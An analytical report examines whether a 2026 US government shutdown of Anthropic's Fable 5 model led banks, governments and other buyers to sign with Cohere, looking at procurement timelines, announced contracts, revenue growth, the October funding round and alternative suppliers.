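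A bank in Frankfurt already bears the risk of answering to the German government, and Canada is an unlikely adversary. A buyer in Brazil or India might reasonably see less difference between depending on Canada and depending on the United States. Running the model on its own premises would protect either buyer equally, because a Canadian order could not reach that copy any more easily than an American order could.

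Private deployment also limits what a court could demand from Cohere. Cohere's *Enterprise Data Commitments* (2025) says the company receives neither the prompts nor the outputs of privately deployed models. Cohere would therefore have no record of a bank's conversations to hand over.

### A European bank's timetable

A hypothetical European bank uses Fable 5 to write software and to answer employees' questions about a million internal documents. Few real banks would have had both running in three days, so this example exaggerates the harm. On Saturday, June 13, the bank changes a setting to send both jobs to Opus 4.8. On Monday it decides it also wants a supplier outside the US and contacts Cohere.

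The bank can download Command A+ and start testing it without waiting for a salesperson. VentureBeat reports that the model runs on a single Nvidia B200 chip or two of the older H100s, which a large bank may already have. The software team tries the model on past projects and probably gives up within a week. The document team has more reason to continue. For its test, it needs a few hundred real questions with known answers, and employees to judge the results.

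The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks to investigate technology suppliers and to have exit plans for those that support critical work. Private deployment makes part of this easier, because the documents never leave the bank. The bank's security staff must still inspect a new company's software before it runs inside the bank's network.

During procurement, the two sides negotiate the price, contract length, liability, and what happens if a government blocks updates. The bank may also ask other suppliers for offers.

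**Installation.** Cohere's *Private deployments* page says that setup usually takes less than a day once the customer has signed. This presumably applies only when the hardware is already in place.

**Migration.** Numbers from one search model generally do not work with another, so the bank has to process all its documents again with Embed. If each document has 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), the total is 5 billion tokens, which would cost $400 at Cohere's price of $0.08 per million for Embed 5 Fast on its own service. Staff time will cost far more, because people have to reconnect the access permissions, rewrite the instructions they had tuned for Claude and check the answers.

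Cohere publishes a typical duration only for installation. According to the headline of a customer story on Cohere's website, the cloud company CoreWeave used North to change its customer support in 90 days. CoreWeave rents out AI computing, so it is likely to be quicker than a bank. The other durations in this table are assumptions, and those in the fast case are deliberately favorable to Cohere.

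| Step | Fast case | Slow case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 2 weeks | 6 weeks | Assumption |
| Security review | 3 weeks | 10 weeks | Assumption |
| Procurement | 3 weeks | 12 weeks | Assumption |
| Installation | 1 day | 1 day | Cohere |
| Migration | 4 weeks | 13 weeks | Assumption (fast), CoreWeave's 90 days (slow) |
| Total | About 12 weeks | About 41 weeks | |

The June shutdown lasted 19 days. Even in the fast case, the bank would have only just finished testing when Fable 5 came back on July 1, and it would have the new system running in early September. Doing the security review and the negotiations at the same time could save a few weeks, but the total would still be much longer than 19 days. A ministry could take even longer, because EU procurement rules normally require at least 30 days for bidders to respond to an open tender, or 15 if the buyer can show that the need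 is urgent.

Cohere therefore could not help this bank during the June shutdown, but it could help in a later one. By July the software team would be back on Fable 5. The document team might continue with Cohere, especially if the bank's regulator wanted a credible exit plan. Any resulting contract would cover search, and coding would stay with Anthropic.

On this timetable, if the bank started on June 15, it would sign around August 10 in the fast case and December 28 in the slow one. So a deal that Cohere announced in late June or July had almost certainly begun before the shutdown, and some buyers who called in June could still be negotiating in December.

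## Which contracts did Cohere sign after June?

Cohere and its partners announced six commercial agreements between June 12 and early December 2026, none of which is known to be connected to the June shutdown. Two are with the University of Toronto and TD Bank, which will use Cohere's products themselves. The other four are mainly with companies that will sell or install the products for others. None of the buyers is a government, although Joelle Pineau said in June that Cohere had received inquiries from governments around the world.

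### How to tell whether the shutdown led to a contract

The best evidence that the shutdown led to a contract would be a statement from the buyer or from Cohere. For example, a bank might say it signed because of the order against Anthropic, or a ministry might publish a tender for a model that keeps running if a foreign government cuts off the supplier.

When there is no statement of why a buyer signed, the dates can help show whether the shutdown led to the deal. If the buyer was already negotiating with Cohere on June 12, the shutdown did not start the deal, though it may have sped it up or made it bigger. In the example of the European bank, eight weeks from first call to signature was fast, so an agreement that became public before about August 10 probably began before the shutdown.

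Coverage of the six agreements does not say which of the organisations used Claude. Even if it did, that would be limited evidence of whether the shutdown prompted the agreements. A company that relied on OpenAI could also have turned to Cohere because of the shutdown, and a Claude customer might have wanted Cohere's search products anyway.

An agreement counts here as linked to the shutdown if the buyer or Cohere gave the shutdown as a reason. It counts as unrelated if the deal itself was probably under way before June 12, and as possibly linked if the evidence fits either explanation.

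### The six agreements

| Announced (2026) | Buyer or partner | Country | Product | Value | Type | Link to the shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 16 | University of Toronto | Canada | North | Not disclosed | Multi-year partnership, for the university's own use | Probably unrelated |
| July 30 | Carahsoft | US | North and Cohere's models | Not disclosed | Reseller partnership | Probably unrelated |
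| Mid-September | OpenText | Canada | AI agents for governments and regulated industries | Not disclosed | Product partnership | Possibly linked |
| September 22 | TD Bank | Canada | Cohere's models and AI agents | Up to C$25 million over three years | Expansion of an earlier trial | Possibly linked |
| October 5 | PwC | Canada first, then other countries | North and Cohere's models | Not disclosed | Joint selling alliance | Possibly linked |
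| November 17 | HCLTech | India, for work in Canada and Germany | AI systems for insurance, finance and manufacturing | Not disclosed | Installation partnership | Possibly linked |

The table leaves out an August partnership with the University of Waterloo, which is about training AI talent. It also leaves out the Canadian government's investment in Cohere, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2026), in *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*, described as equity.

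### The University of Toronto and TD Bank

The University of Toronto is building an AI platform for its staff and students, and Cohere's North will coordinate tasks within it. Users should be able to find information across the university's separate systems while the university keeps control of sensitive data. Cohere will also support the university's AI Kitchen, a secure environment for trying out AI tools (Cohere, 2026).

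Cohere's partnership with the University of Toronto came 34 days after the order against Anthropic. A large university would have had to move very fast to choose a supplier and agree a multi-year partnership in that time. The university and Cohere also knew each other well, since Cohere's three founders studied there. University of Toronto's *U of T partnership with Cohere sets the stage for responsible AI* describes the university as "taking ownership of its AI future", which resembles Cohere's sales pitch for sovereign AI. But universities and governments were using that language before June, and Cohere's announcement does not mention Anthropic.

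The timing fits for TD Bank, which announced its agreement on September 22. That was 14 weeks after Pineau's interview with Bloomberg, between the fast and slow cases in the bank example. The agreement is the only one of the six with a published value. TD will spend up to C$25 million (about US$18 million) over three years on work between Cohere and Layer 6, an AI company that TD bought in 2018 and turned into its research centre. The two teams will work together in Toronto and look for ways to use AI agents in the bank.

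However, TD had known Cohere for years. *TD puts Canadian AI contender Cohere's language models to the test* (Brownell and Hemmadi, 2024) reported that the bank's chief AI scientist, Maksims Volkovs, met Cohere's team in 2020. In July 2024, TD signed a deal to test Cohere's models against competing models. Volkovs said TD would judge them on accuracy, speed and cost, but did not list the risk of losing access. He hoped Cohere's smaller models could match a much larger one on the bank's own tasks while costing less to run.

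TD Bank says on its website that it uses Cohere as a vendor and also invests in the company through a fund run by Radical Ventures, a Toronto venture capital firm.

The shutdown could still have persuaded TD to turn a long trial into a larger commitment, but TD's recent investment pledge is a simpler explanation for the date. Earlier in September, TD had promised C$150 billion over five years for important sectors of the Canadian economy, including AI, according to BNN Bloomberg's *TD Bank announces $25M collaboration with Cohere to facilitate AI adoption* (2026). A deal with Canada's best-known AI company was an obvious way to show that TD was acting on that pledge.

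The two companies' statements about the deal fit this explanation better than they fit the shutdown. Nichols (2026) reported in *TD's Layer 6 and Cohere embark on $25-million AI collaboration* that TD executive Rizwan Khalfan argued on stage for more partnerships between Canadian companies. Cohere's finance chief, François Chadwick, talked about the return on AI spending and said he had been having more conversations about it over the past six to 12 months, a period that began well before June.

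The deal is also small for Cohere. If TD spent the full amount evenly, it would come to about US$6 million a year, or 2.5% of Cohere's $240 million ARR in April. Cohere may receive less, because the money will fund a joint project and some could pay for TD's own staff and computers. But TD calls this an initial investment, so a successful project could lead to a larger contract.

### Companies that will sell Cohere's products

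Carahsoft, which sells software to American public bodies, says that agencies can now order Cohere's products through several existing purchasing agreements, including one run by NASA and another for state governments (Carahsoft, 2026). This saves an agency from starting a new procurement. Cohere also has clearance under FedRAMP, the US government's security approval scheme for cloud services, through a company called Second Front Systems. The announcement does not name any agency that has bought Cohere's products.

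Cohere's partnership with Carahsoft was more likely part of its existing plan for the American public sector than a response to the June shutdown. The order targeted foreigners, so American agencies probably had the least reason of any public bodies to react. The companies also announced the partnership less than seven weeks after the order, and preparing to sell through so many government agreements takes time.

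The next three partnerships came late enough that they could have begun after the shutdown. OpenText, a Canadian software company, will work with Cohere to help governments and regulated organisations adopt AI, according to TechNX's *OpenText, Cohere to bring AI to governments, regulated industries*. PwC, the accounting and consulting firm, will advise clients who use Cohere's models and North. HCLTech, an Indian technology services company, became one of Cohere's preferred systems integrators (companies that connect new software to a client's existing systems) for Canada and Germany, according to EconoTimes' *HCLTech and Cohere Plan Sovereign AI Projects in Canada and Germany*.

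A consulting firm would have had good reason to sign such a deal if its clients suddenly wanted a supplier outside the US. Cohere would have had good reason too, because partners could install its products for more customers than its own staff could serve.

Cohere was recruiting partners long before the shutdown. When the telecoms company Bell Canada signed up in July 2025, The Logic reported that McKinsey, Accenture and Fujitsu were already building applications on Cohere's models for their clients. Dell was then selling servers with North installed. Cohere launched a formal partner programme in October 2025, according to its news page. The deals with PwC and HCLTech seem to continue that effort, and it would be hard to tell whether the shutdown made them more likely.

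None of these agreements guarantees Cohere a sale. Stan (2026) noted in *PwC and Cohere form an enterprise AI alliance, launching first in Canada* that the companies disclosed no client, contract value or timetable. If PwC had introduced a bank to Cohere on the day of the announcement, the bank would sign between the end of November and the following April, under the same assumptions as before.

### When did Cohere's best-known customers sign?

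Cohere named six customers when it announced its funding round on October 29: Bell Canada, Fujitsu, RBC, TD Bank, PwC and the German shipbuilder TKMS. Five of the six already had an agreement with Cohere before June.

| Customer | Earliest known agreement | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| TD Bank | July 2024 | Testing Cohere's models against competitors |
| RBC | Before July 28, 2025 | Developing a version of North for banks |
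| Fujitsu | By July 2025 | Building applications on Cohere's models for clients |
| Bell Canada | July 28, 2025 | Using Cohere's products and selling them |
| TKMS | January 13, 2026 | Exploring AI for submarines |
| PwC | October 5, 2026 | Selling Cohere's products together |

RBC and Fujitsu may have signed earlier than the table suggests. RBC was already Cohere's most prominent Canadian customer when Bell joined, according to The Logic. Cohere listed RBC, Bell and Fujitsu among its strategic partners in an August 2025 funding announcement carried by PSP Investments.

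PwC is therefore the only one of the six whose first known agreement came after the shutdown. Cohere counts PwC as a customer, so the firm may be using the software itself as well as selling it. The terms of any purchase are not public.

TKMS is a "customer" of Cohere only in a loose sense, because their agreement falls short of a navy buying licences. In January, TKMS (2026) announced a "teaming agreement" to explore AI for the submarines that Canada was planning to buy. Possible uses included training crews, managing information on board and helping officers make decisions. The work was research, prototypes and evaluation, according to Naval Today's *TKMS partners with AI firm on Canadian Patrol Submarine Project* (2026).

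Cohere could still sign a large contract with TKMS. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Milliarden-Deal* reported that Canada chose the German submarines in July. TKMS may therefore now need the AI tools it had been exploring with Cohere. This would be a post-June contract between a European defence company and a sovereign AI supplier, but it would result much more from Canada's choice of submarine than from what happened to Fable 5.

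### Governments

Canada is the only national government with well-documented purchases from Cohere, and all the known ones came before the shutdown. Hemmadi (2026), in *Cohere lands significant AI deal with federal innovation department*, described three:

- The Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency, had a contract with Cohere. Its value is not public.
- In November 2025, Shared Services Canada, which runs much of the government's computing, paid C$339,000 to use Cohere's models in CanChat, an AI assistant for public servants.
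- In April 2026, the federal innovation department began giving up to 1,400 of its roughly 5,900 employees access to North. They use it to search, summarise and draft documents, and to automate tasks.

These purchases are separate from the non-binding agreement that Cohere and two Canadian ministers signed in August 2025, in which the government agreed only to explore using Cohere's products. The first large deployment after that agreement was the innovation department's contract in April 2026. Cohere's head of Canadian public sector sales, Sohail Manoussi, had called that contract a blueprint for the rest of the government, but since June no one has announced that the agreement has become binding or that another department has bought North.

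The innovation department's contract also gives some idea of how slowly a willing government buys. Cohere demonstrated North to the department in May 2025, the department's technology staff then tested it, and the contract became public 11 months after the demonstration. The department was already using a Cohere model to summarise parliamentary committee meetings. At the same speed, a foreign ministry that first contacted Cohere in June 2026 would announce a contract in May 2027.

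The CanChat contract is worth C$339,000 (about US$240,000), or a tenth of a percent of Cohere's ARR in April. A department-wide rollout of North could be worth much more because Cohere usually charges for it by the number of users, but the government did not disclose the innovation department's price. Cohere would need many contracts the size of CanChat, or a few far larger ones, for government sales to noticeably raise its revenue.

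Québec's digital ministry and Cohere announced a memorandum of understanding on June 9, just before the shutdown and the same day Anthropic released Fable 5. McLauchlan (2026), in *Cohere signs exploratory AI agreement with Québec government*, reported that the memorandum covers workshops and discussions, involves no money and is not a contract. The minister, France-Élaine Duranceau, connected it to Québec's "vision of digital sovereignty". If Québec buys from Cohere in 2027, the shutdown may have strengthened the case for doing so, but the province was already interested.

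No new government purchase outside Canada was publicly known by early December. Cohere announced a partnership with the British and Canadian governments in June 2025, a year before the shutdown. Its known partners in Japan and South Korea are companies such as Fujitsu and LG CNS. The Saudi telecoms company STC Group was a customer for North by April 2026.

Cohere is mainly the buyer in another Saudi deal. Telecompaper's *Cohere teams up with Humain to deliver sovereign AI in Middle East* reports that Humain, a Saudi AI company, will supply computing capacity for Cohere's next models by the end of 2027. The companies also plan to develop models together.

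In Germany, Cohere was still waiting in October to complete its merger with Aleph Alpha. European governments may also have had a legal reason to wait. Stan reports that the EU's draft Cloud and AI Development Act sets out four levels of sovereignty for sensitive public work in fields such as health and the courts. The highest level requires European ownership and control, staff who are EU nationals, and independence from the laws of other countries. The merged company might not qualify for that level, because Cohere is Canadian and its existing shareholders would own most of the company. Any German official who contacted Cohere in June to find a supplier beyond the US government's reach could have learned of this problem by October.

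### What the public record could be missing

Cohere said in October that it had 300 customers, and it named six. Some of the others could easily have signed because of the shutdown without anyone outside Cohere and the customer knowing.

Cohere's way of selling makes this more likely. Sacra's *Cohere Private Deployments Shift Capex* says that customers such as RBC and Fujitsu run its models on their own infrastructure, so nothing on a public website would reveal which model they use. Banks and defence companies also tend to keep quiet about their suppliers, because the information could help an attacker. Even public deals can be easy to miss, since Cohere's news page leaves out the agreements with TD, Carahsoft and Québec.

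Sales through partners are even harder to find. If an American agency buys North through the reseller Carahsoft, government records may list the order under Carahsoft rather than Cohere. If a company buys a Dell server with North on it, the sale may never be announced.

Government purchases should eventually be easier to find, but the table draws on announcements and news reports, not a search of procurement databases, so it could be missing small contracts. Canadian federal departments disclose contracts worth more than C$10,000 every quarter, so one signed in October 2026 may not be published until the end of January. Intelligence agencies can keep theirs secret for much longer.

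Cohere had a strong reason to publicise any customer it gained because of the shutdown. A well-known bank or ministry that had moved work away from Claude would have been a good example to show investors. But the list Cohere offered was mostly older relationships. Any customers it gained from the shutdown may have refused to be named, or their trials may not have finished. Either way, by the end of October Cohere probably had no large new contract from the shutdown that it was free to talk about.

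The number of announcements did not jump either. Between January and June 11, at least five organisations signed agreements to use or explore Cohere's technology: TKMS, Canada's innovation department, Indra, Multiverse Computing and Québec. In the nearly six months after the shutdown, two did so, the University of Toronto and TD, or three if PwC is included. Most of the five earlier agreements were exploratory, so the lower count does not mean that Cohere's sales fell. If many of the June callers became customers, they did so without a public announcement, and the effect should be easier to see in Cohere's total revenue than in its press releases.

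## Did Cohere's revenue and customer numbers grow faster after June?

Cohere's revenue grew quickly in 2026, but nothing public shows that it grew faster after the June shutdown. On October 29 the company said its annual recurring revenue (ARR) had risen by more than 165% in the year to the end of September, and its customer count 20-fold to 300. More than eight of those twelve months came before June 12. Public figures also suggest Cohere was adding revenue more slowly in 2026 than at the end of 2025.

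### What Cohere reported and what it left out

Cohere gave both figures when it announced the first close of its Series E funding round, Dina reports. It gave only a growth rate for ARR, although a year earlier, in October 2025, it had said its annualized revenue had reached $150 million, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere to Offer Secondary Sale of Employee Shares* (2025).

There is also no public ARR figure for a date near the shutdown. The $240 million that news outlets quoted in April 2026 is from the end of 2025, and the true figure was probably higher by April. It comes from a memo Cohere sent to investors in February, which CNBC obtained. Cohere declined to comment on the memo, according to BetaKit's *Cohere reportedly soars past revenue target, with $240-million USD ARR*.

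Cohere did not say how much of the growth came from new customers rather than existing ones buying more. *英伟达站台参投，加拿大AI新贵估值突破200亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, reports that finance chief François Chadwick said the company had attracted customers by stressing security and efficiency at a time of rising computing costs and AI-driven hacking. Sacra attributes the growth to new customers and larger contracts after the launch of North. Neither explanation mentions the June shutdown. Chadwick was raising money for a sovereign AI company, so he had good reason to mention the shutdown if it had produced noticeable revenue.

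Cohere had already told investors in the February memo, four months before the US order, "Our sales pipeline continues to grow." Joelle Pineau's remark about a full pipeline therefore doesn't by itself show that growth sped up after the order.

### How much revenue did Cohere add?

Cohere has not published its ARR for the end of September 2025, which is needed to convert 165% growth into dollars. The nearest figure is the $150 million it announced on October 20. Growth of 165% from that figure would have brought ARR to about $398 million a year later.

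Cohere ended 2025 at about $240 million. On this estimate it then added $158 million in nine months, or $17.5 million a month. In the last three months of 2025 it had added about $90 million, or $30 million a month.

The table lists that estimate alongside earlier figures, some of them from Asplund's *Cohere at $150M ARR*, an analysis published by Sacra. The analysis treats the $150 million as the figure for the end of September.

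| Date | ARR | Added per month since the previous figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | $22 million | | Asplund |
| End of 2024 | $62 million | $4 million | Sacra |
| May 2025 | $100 million | $8 million | Asplund |
| September 2025 | $150 million | $11 million | Cohere, announced in October |
| End of 2025 | $240 million | $30 million | Cohere's investor memo |
| September 2026 | $398 million | $17.5 million | Estimate from Cohere's growth rate |

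The slowdown is larger in percentage terms. ARR rose 60% in the last quarter of 2025 and then about 66% over the next three quarters combined.

The end of 2025 is a demanding comparison, though, because software companies often sign more contracts in the last quarter, when many businesses spend what is left of their annual budgets. Cohere added more revenue per month in 2026 than in the summer of 2025, but from a larger base, so its monthly growth rate fell from about 9% to just under 6%.

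The late-2025 jump may also be partly due to a difference in definitions. Bloomberg described the $150 million as annualized revenue, which companies usually project from recent sales. CNBC described the $240 million as ARR, in which some companies include contracts that haven't started yet. If Cohere's two figures differed in this way, its revenue grew less in late 2025 than it appears, and its growth slowed less in 2026.

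The results also depend on the starting figure. Cohere was growing fast in October 2025, so its ARR three weeks before the announcement could have been nearer $130 million. ARR could also have passed $150 million some time before Cohere announced it. All the results in this table are estimates and assume a year-end figure of $240 million.

| ARR in September 2025 | ARR in September 2026 | Added per month, October to December 2025 | Added per month, January to September 2026 |
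|---|---|---|---|
| $130 million | $345 million | $37 million | $12 million |
| $150 million | $398 million | $30 million | $17.5 million |
| $170 million | $451 million | $23 million | $23 million |

Cohere's growth in 2026 would match its pace in late 2025 only if its ARR was about $170 million in September 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the $150 million announced in late October. It also conflicts with the investor memo's claim of more than 50% growth a quarter throughout 2025. If ARR grew that fast in the last quarter, it was below $160 million at the end of September.

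The memo's claim of 50% quarterly growth is not entirely reliable. Four such quarters would multiply ARR by five, but Sacra's figures for 2025 show it rising about fourfold. Either Sacra's estimate for the end of 2024 is too high or Cohere described an uneven year generously. Even so, slower growth in 2026 is more likely than not.

### Did growth pick up after June 12?

Cohere's growth could have surged in the summer even if its average for the first nine months of 2026 was slower. Its growth figure covers 365 days, 254 before the order against Anthropic and 111 from that day on. Without an ARR figure for June, the September total can't show how much of the growth came after the order.

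The next table starts from $240 million at the end of 2025 and ends at $398 million. Each case uses an invented monthly pace before the shutdown, and the other two columns are calculated from it.

| Added per month before June 12 | ARR on June 12 | Added per month from June 12 to September 30 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $293 million | $29 million |
| $17.5 million | $333 million | $17.5 million |
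| $25 million | $373 million | $7 million |

In the first case, Cohere's growth almost tripled after the shutdown, and in the last it collapsed. The October announcement is consistent with all of the cases, and would also be consistent with a good summer for Cohere that had nothing to do with Anthropic.

September was also early to look for the effect. In the European bank example, a company that called in June would sign between August and December. The September figure would therefore miss most of the revenue from serious June callers, no matter how many eventually bought.

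Any early effect would also be too small to detect. In the earlier worked example, 1,000 inquiries led to 20 ordinary contracts and added $10 million to ARR, but changing the assumed starting figure by $20 million changes the September estimate by $53 million.

Cohere's ARR for December 2026 would be a better test, especially with a June figure to compare it with. Investors received the 2025 year-end figure in February, so they may get the 2026 figure early in 2027.

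### Revenue from acquisitions

Cohere can also raise its ARR by buying companies that already have customers. On November 13, Cohere said it had completed four acquisitions in 2026. Only one of them is likely to have affected the September figure.

| Company | What it does | Timing | Could its revenue be in the September figure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant AI | Data analysis for drug companies | Announced in May | Yes, if the deal closed by then |
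| Aleph Alpha | AI for German government and industry | Agreement signed September 16, still open on October 30 | Probably not |
| AISLE | Finds and repairs software vulnerabilities | Letter of intent October 15, completion announced November 13 | No |
| cubic | Reviews computer code with AI | Announced November 13 | No |

*拟融资334亿！英伟达投的大模型独角兽又融资，冲击加拿大史上最大单轮融资纪录* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 智东西, reported on October 30 that Cohere's merger with Aleph Alpha was not yet complete. Two weeks later, Cohere listed the merger among its completed deals without giving a closing date. The merger would have added little to Cohere's revenue anyway if Aleph Alpha's revenue was still close to its 2023 level of under €1 million.

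Reliant AI brought Cohere customer relationships with the drug companies GSK, Medicus Pharma and Kyowa Kirin, according to Baker McKenzie. Reliant's revenue is not public. If it contributed $5 million to ARR, Cohere's own growth over the year would fall from 165% to about 162%. A $20 million contribution would reduce that growth to about 152%, and the pace in 2026 to roughly $15 million a month. Cohere's growth was therefore mostly its own, but acquisitions slightly weaken the case that the shutdown boosted it.

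The problem gets worse from the last quarter of 2026, because a year-end figure may include all four companies. Anyone attributing a December jump to the June callers would first need to adjust for that.

### Who are the 300 customers?

A 20-fold increase to 300 customers means that Cohere had about 15 a year earlier, which is surprisingly few for a company with $150 million in annualized revenue. By October 2025, Asplund had named Oracle, RBC, Fujitsu and LG as customers on multi-year contracts, and Bell Canada and TD Bank also had agreements. If the total was about 15, Cohere had only about nine customers besides these six.

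Cohere had also sold access to its models over the internet since 2022. Sacra describes a pay-as-you-go plan that charges by the amount of text processed, which suits individual developers and small projects. If everyone who paid for that service is counted, Cohere almost certainly had far more than 15 customers in 2025, and probably more than 300 in 2026.

Cohere has not explained what it counted. It may have counted organisations that use North, which launched in January 2025. A new product could easily have had 15 business customers that September and 300 a year later, and Sacra links Cohere's recent growth to North. Cohere may instead have counted large organisations with private deployment contracts. It may also have started to include customers that came through resellers or acquisitions, and this broader definition would then account for part of the increase.

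Cohere seems to define "customer" loosely. The names it chose to publish include TKMS, whose known agreement is only exploratory, and PwC, which is mainly a sales partner. Some of the 300 may therefore pay Cohere very little.

If the customer count and ARR do cover the same business, the average customer became much smaller:

- September 2025: $150 million divided by 15 customers is $10 million each.
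- September 2026: $398 million divided by 300 customers is about $1.3 million each.

The 285 newcomers would be smaller still, paying an average of about $870,000 a year if the original 15 continued to pay $150 million between them. Contracts of that size are plausible, since they fall between the Canadian government's CanChat contract and the most that TD Bank could spend in a year.

Worried Claude users adding Cohere as a reserve supplier could explain the many small new contracts. So could Cohere selling a ready-made product to more organisations, which it had begun doing well before June. If the 285 had signed at an even rate over the year, about 87 would have done so after the shutdown began. Nobody outside Cohere knows the actual number, which could be much lower or higher.

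Average ARR per customer is meaningful only if the ARR and customer figures cover the same customers. If the 300 are only North users, for example, dividing Cohere's total ARR by 300 would wrongly include what other customers pay for Embed, Rerank or Command. Because of this uncertainty, the customer count is weaker evidence than the ARR growth, even though a 20-fold rise sounds more dramatic.

### The October funding round

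The largest sums connected with Cohere after June came from investors. Cohere is seeking up to C$7 billion (about US$5 billion) in its Series E, at a valuation of C$35.7 billion. Schwarz Group's companies lead the round with the roughly $600 million they promised in April. The new investors include the Canadian government, Bell Ventures and Bullhound Capital. Nvidia, Inovia Capital and Prosperity7 Ventures had invested before.

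Cohere gave no total for the first close, but Dina reports that Chadwick told Bloomberg the close included "most of it". Taken literally, that means more than $2.5 billion, though the full C$7 billion was still a target.

Canada agreed to invest up to C$1.6 billion (about US$1.14 billion). The government will pay in stages, and Cohere has promised to create at least 1,000 more technology jobs in Canada by 2030, according to 智东西. Le Monde Informatique's *Cohere lève jusqu'à 7 Md$ canadien pour accélérer dans l'IA souveraine* reports that Cohere must also keep its headquarters and legal registration in Canada and spend at least C$1.7 billion on computing infrastructure there by 2030.

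None of this money is revenue. It comes from investors, who buy part of the company in the hope that future customers will make their share more valuable. Cohere could raise the full C$7 billion even if the shutdown had not led to a single contract. It would spend the money on training models, computing capacity and expansion into new markets, and any return would come later.

Before the new investment, investors valued Cohere at $20.5 billion, about 52 times its estimated ARR, so they are betting on contracts it has yet to win. Forecasts for the company have been wrong before. In May 2025, BetaKit's *Cohere revenue reports paint mixed picture of growth* relayed a report that Cohere had fallen 85% short of the revenue it projected in 2023. Later in 2025, Cohere beat its $200 million ARR target.

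Some investors also had reasons beyond financial return. Schwarz Group wants to offer Cohere's models on its cloud service. Canada wants jobs, computing capacity and an AI company of its own. BetaKit reported that Canada had put C$240 million into Cohere's Canadian data centre project before the shutdown. Together, the two could supply about $1.7 billion, or a third of the target.

The funding round is still some evidence about demand. People investing hundreds of millions of dollars can usually ask for sales records and a list of likely contracts, so they probably knew more than the public about what had happened to the June inquiries. Their commitments suggest that the records looked promising, but we can't tell whether that was because of Anthropic's customers, banks that had been testing North for a year, or the merger in Germany.

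### How much of the valuation came before the shutdown?

Cohere's valuation appears to have risen only slightly between April and October, excluding new investment. In April, newspapers reported a value of $20 billion for Cohere and Aleph Alpha together. The October figure of C$35.7 billion equals about US$25.5 billion at the exchange rate implied by Canada's investment, but it includes the C$7 billion that Cohere hopes to raise. Without that money the valuation is $20.5 billion, and Chadwick confirmed that this figure excludes the new investment, according to 财联社.

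| Date | Reported valuation | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $7 billion | Cohere |
| April 2026 | About $20 billion | Cohere and Aleph Alpha |
| September 2026 | $20 billion | Cohere and Aleph Alpha |
| October 2026 | $20.5 billion | Cohere before the new money, possibly with Aleph Alpha |

The September valuation appears in the headline of Deutscher (2026), *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*. Cohere's value had therefore almost tripled by April and then hardly changed. If the October figure includes Aleph Alpha, the rise since April was about 2.5%. If it covers Cohere alone, it should be compared with the 90% of the merged company that Cohere's shareholders were to own, which was worth about $18 billion in April, and the rise would be about 14%.

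Cohere's ARR was probably also growing during those six months. When a company's revenue rises but its valuation barely changes, it has mostly met investors' existing expectations. The shutdown may have made investors more confident in the April price, or kept it from falling, but it did not lead them to pay much more.

The shutdown could have had more influence on how much Cohere raised. The company was already planning the round in April, when Chadwick told Mukherjee and Ersen that he hoped to close it within a few months. At that point, Schwarz Group's $600 million was the only public commitment. By the week before September 16, a consortium backed by the Canadian government was reportedly considering another $3 billion, according to ServerNews' *Cohere и Aleph Alpha договорились о слиянии* (2026). In October, Mark Carney, who had called for alternatives after the US order, defended the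 investment as one in choice and security. The shutdown probably made that investment easier to justify, though Ottawa had already been calling Cohere a national champion for about a year.

### Plans for a stock market listing

If Cohere went public, it would have to disclose much more, normally including audited accounts and often quarterly results. These would show whether revenue grew faster in the second half of 2026, and notes on acquisitions could help separate acquired revenue from Cohere's own growth. The disclosures might still not show why customers signed.

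Cohere does not seem to be in a hurry to list its shares. Rieger suggests that a fall in technology shares and the new government money have reduced the pressure to do so. When Gomez discussed a listing with the Wall Street Journal in November, the headline described Cohere's revenue as "surging". That word would fit 165% annual growth whether or not the pace changed in June.

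## Which other suppliers did buyers turn to?

Besides turning to Cohere, organisations that lost Fable 5 on June 12 could go back to an older Claude model, move work to another American company such as OpenAI, sign with a non-American company such as Mistral in France, or download an open-weight model, often a Chinese one. Mistral appears to have gained large customers between April and September, but it was already planning to nearly triple its revenue in 2026. Chinese models were popular with developers before the order, largely because they are cheap.

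Each option protects a buyer against something different.

| Option | What it protects against | What could still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Older Claude model | An order that names only Anthropic's newest models | A wider order, or a failure at Anthropic |
| Another American supplier | A failure at Anthropic, or an order against Anthropic alone | A US order that covers several companies |
| Online service from a non-American supplier | A US order against American models | The supplier's own government, or the loss of American chips or cloud services |
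| Open-weight model on the buyer's own machines | Withdrawal by the developer or a foreign government | A law against using it, or hardware that the buyer cannot replace |

### Going back to an older Claude model

Switching to another Anthropic model was the easiest move, because a customer only had to change a setting. It was probably also the most common. But these customers signed no new contract and kept paying Anthropic, so there is no public record of the switch.

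Older models were also less likely to be the target of a second order. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes an administration official as saying that the government did not see other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. Opus 4.8 was therefore less exposed to an order partly because it was weaker, and a buyer who wanted that protection would have to keep using something less capable than the best model available.

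Customers could also wait. Those who did got Fable 5 back in less than three weeks, but with no assurance that they could keep it. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the outcome as a "fragile truce" between Anthropic and the administration.

### OpenAI and other American suppliers

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored almost as high as Opus 4.8 and was still on sale during the shutdown. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI to strengthen its cyber defences. Institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan, had gained access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, so Japan had a specific model to replace. But its suggestion was no firmer than the inquiries Cohere reported.

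Many companies already had accounts with more than one American supplier and could shift work between them without signing anything, so contracts are a poor guide to these shifts.

Two weeks after the order, OpenAI looked like a less reliable alternative. On June 26 it released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a limited group that the US government had approved, according to Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window*. OpenAI said this arrangement should not "become the long-term default". Its customers lost no working systems, since they had not yet built anything on GPT-5.6. But a buyer who had left Anthropic to secure access to the newest models would have faced much the same problem at OpenAI.

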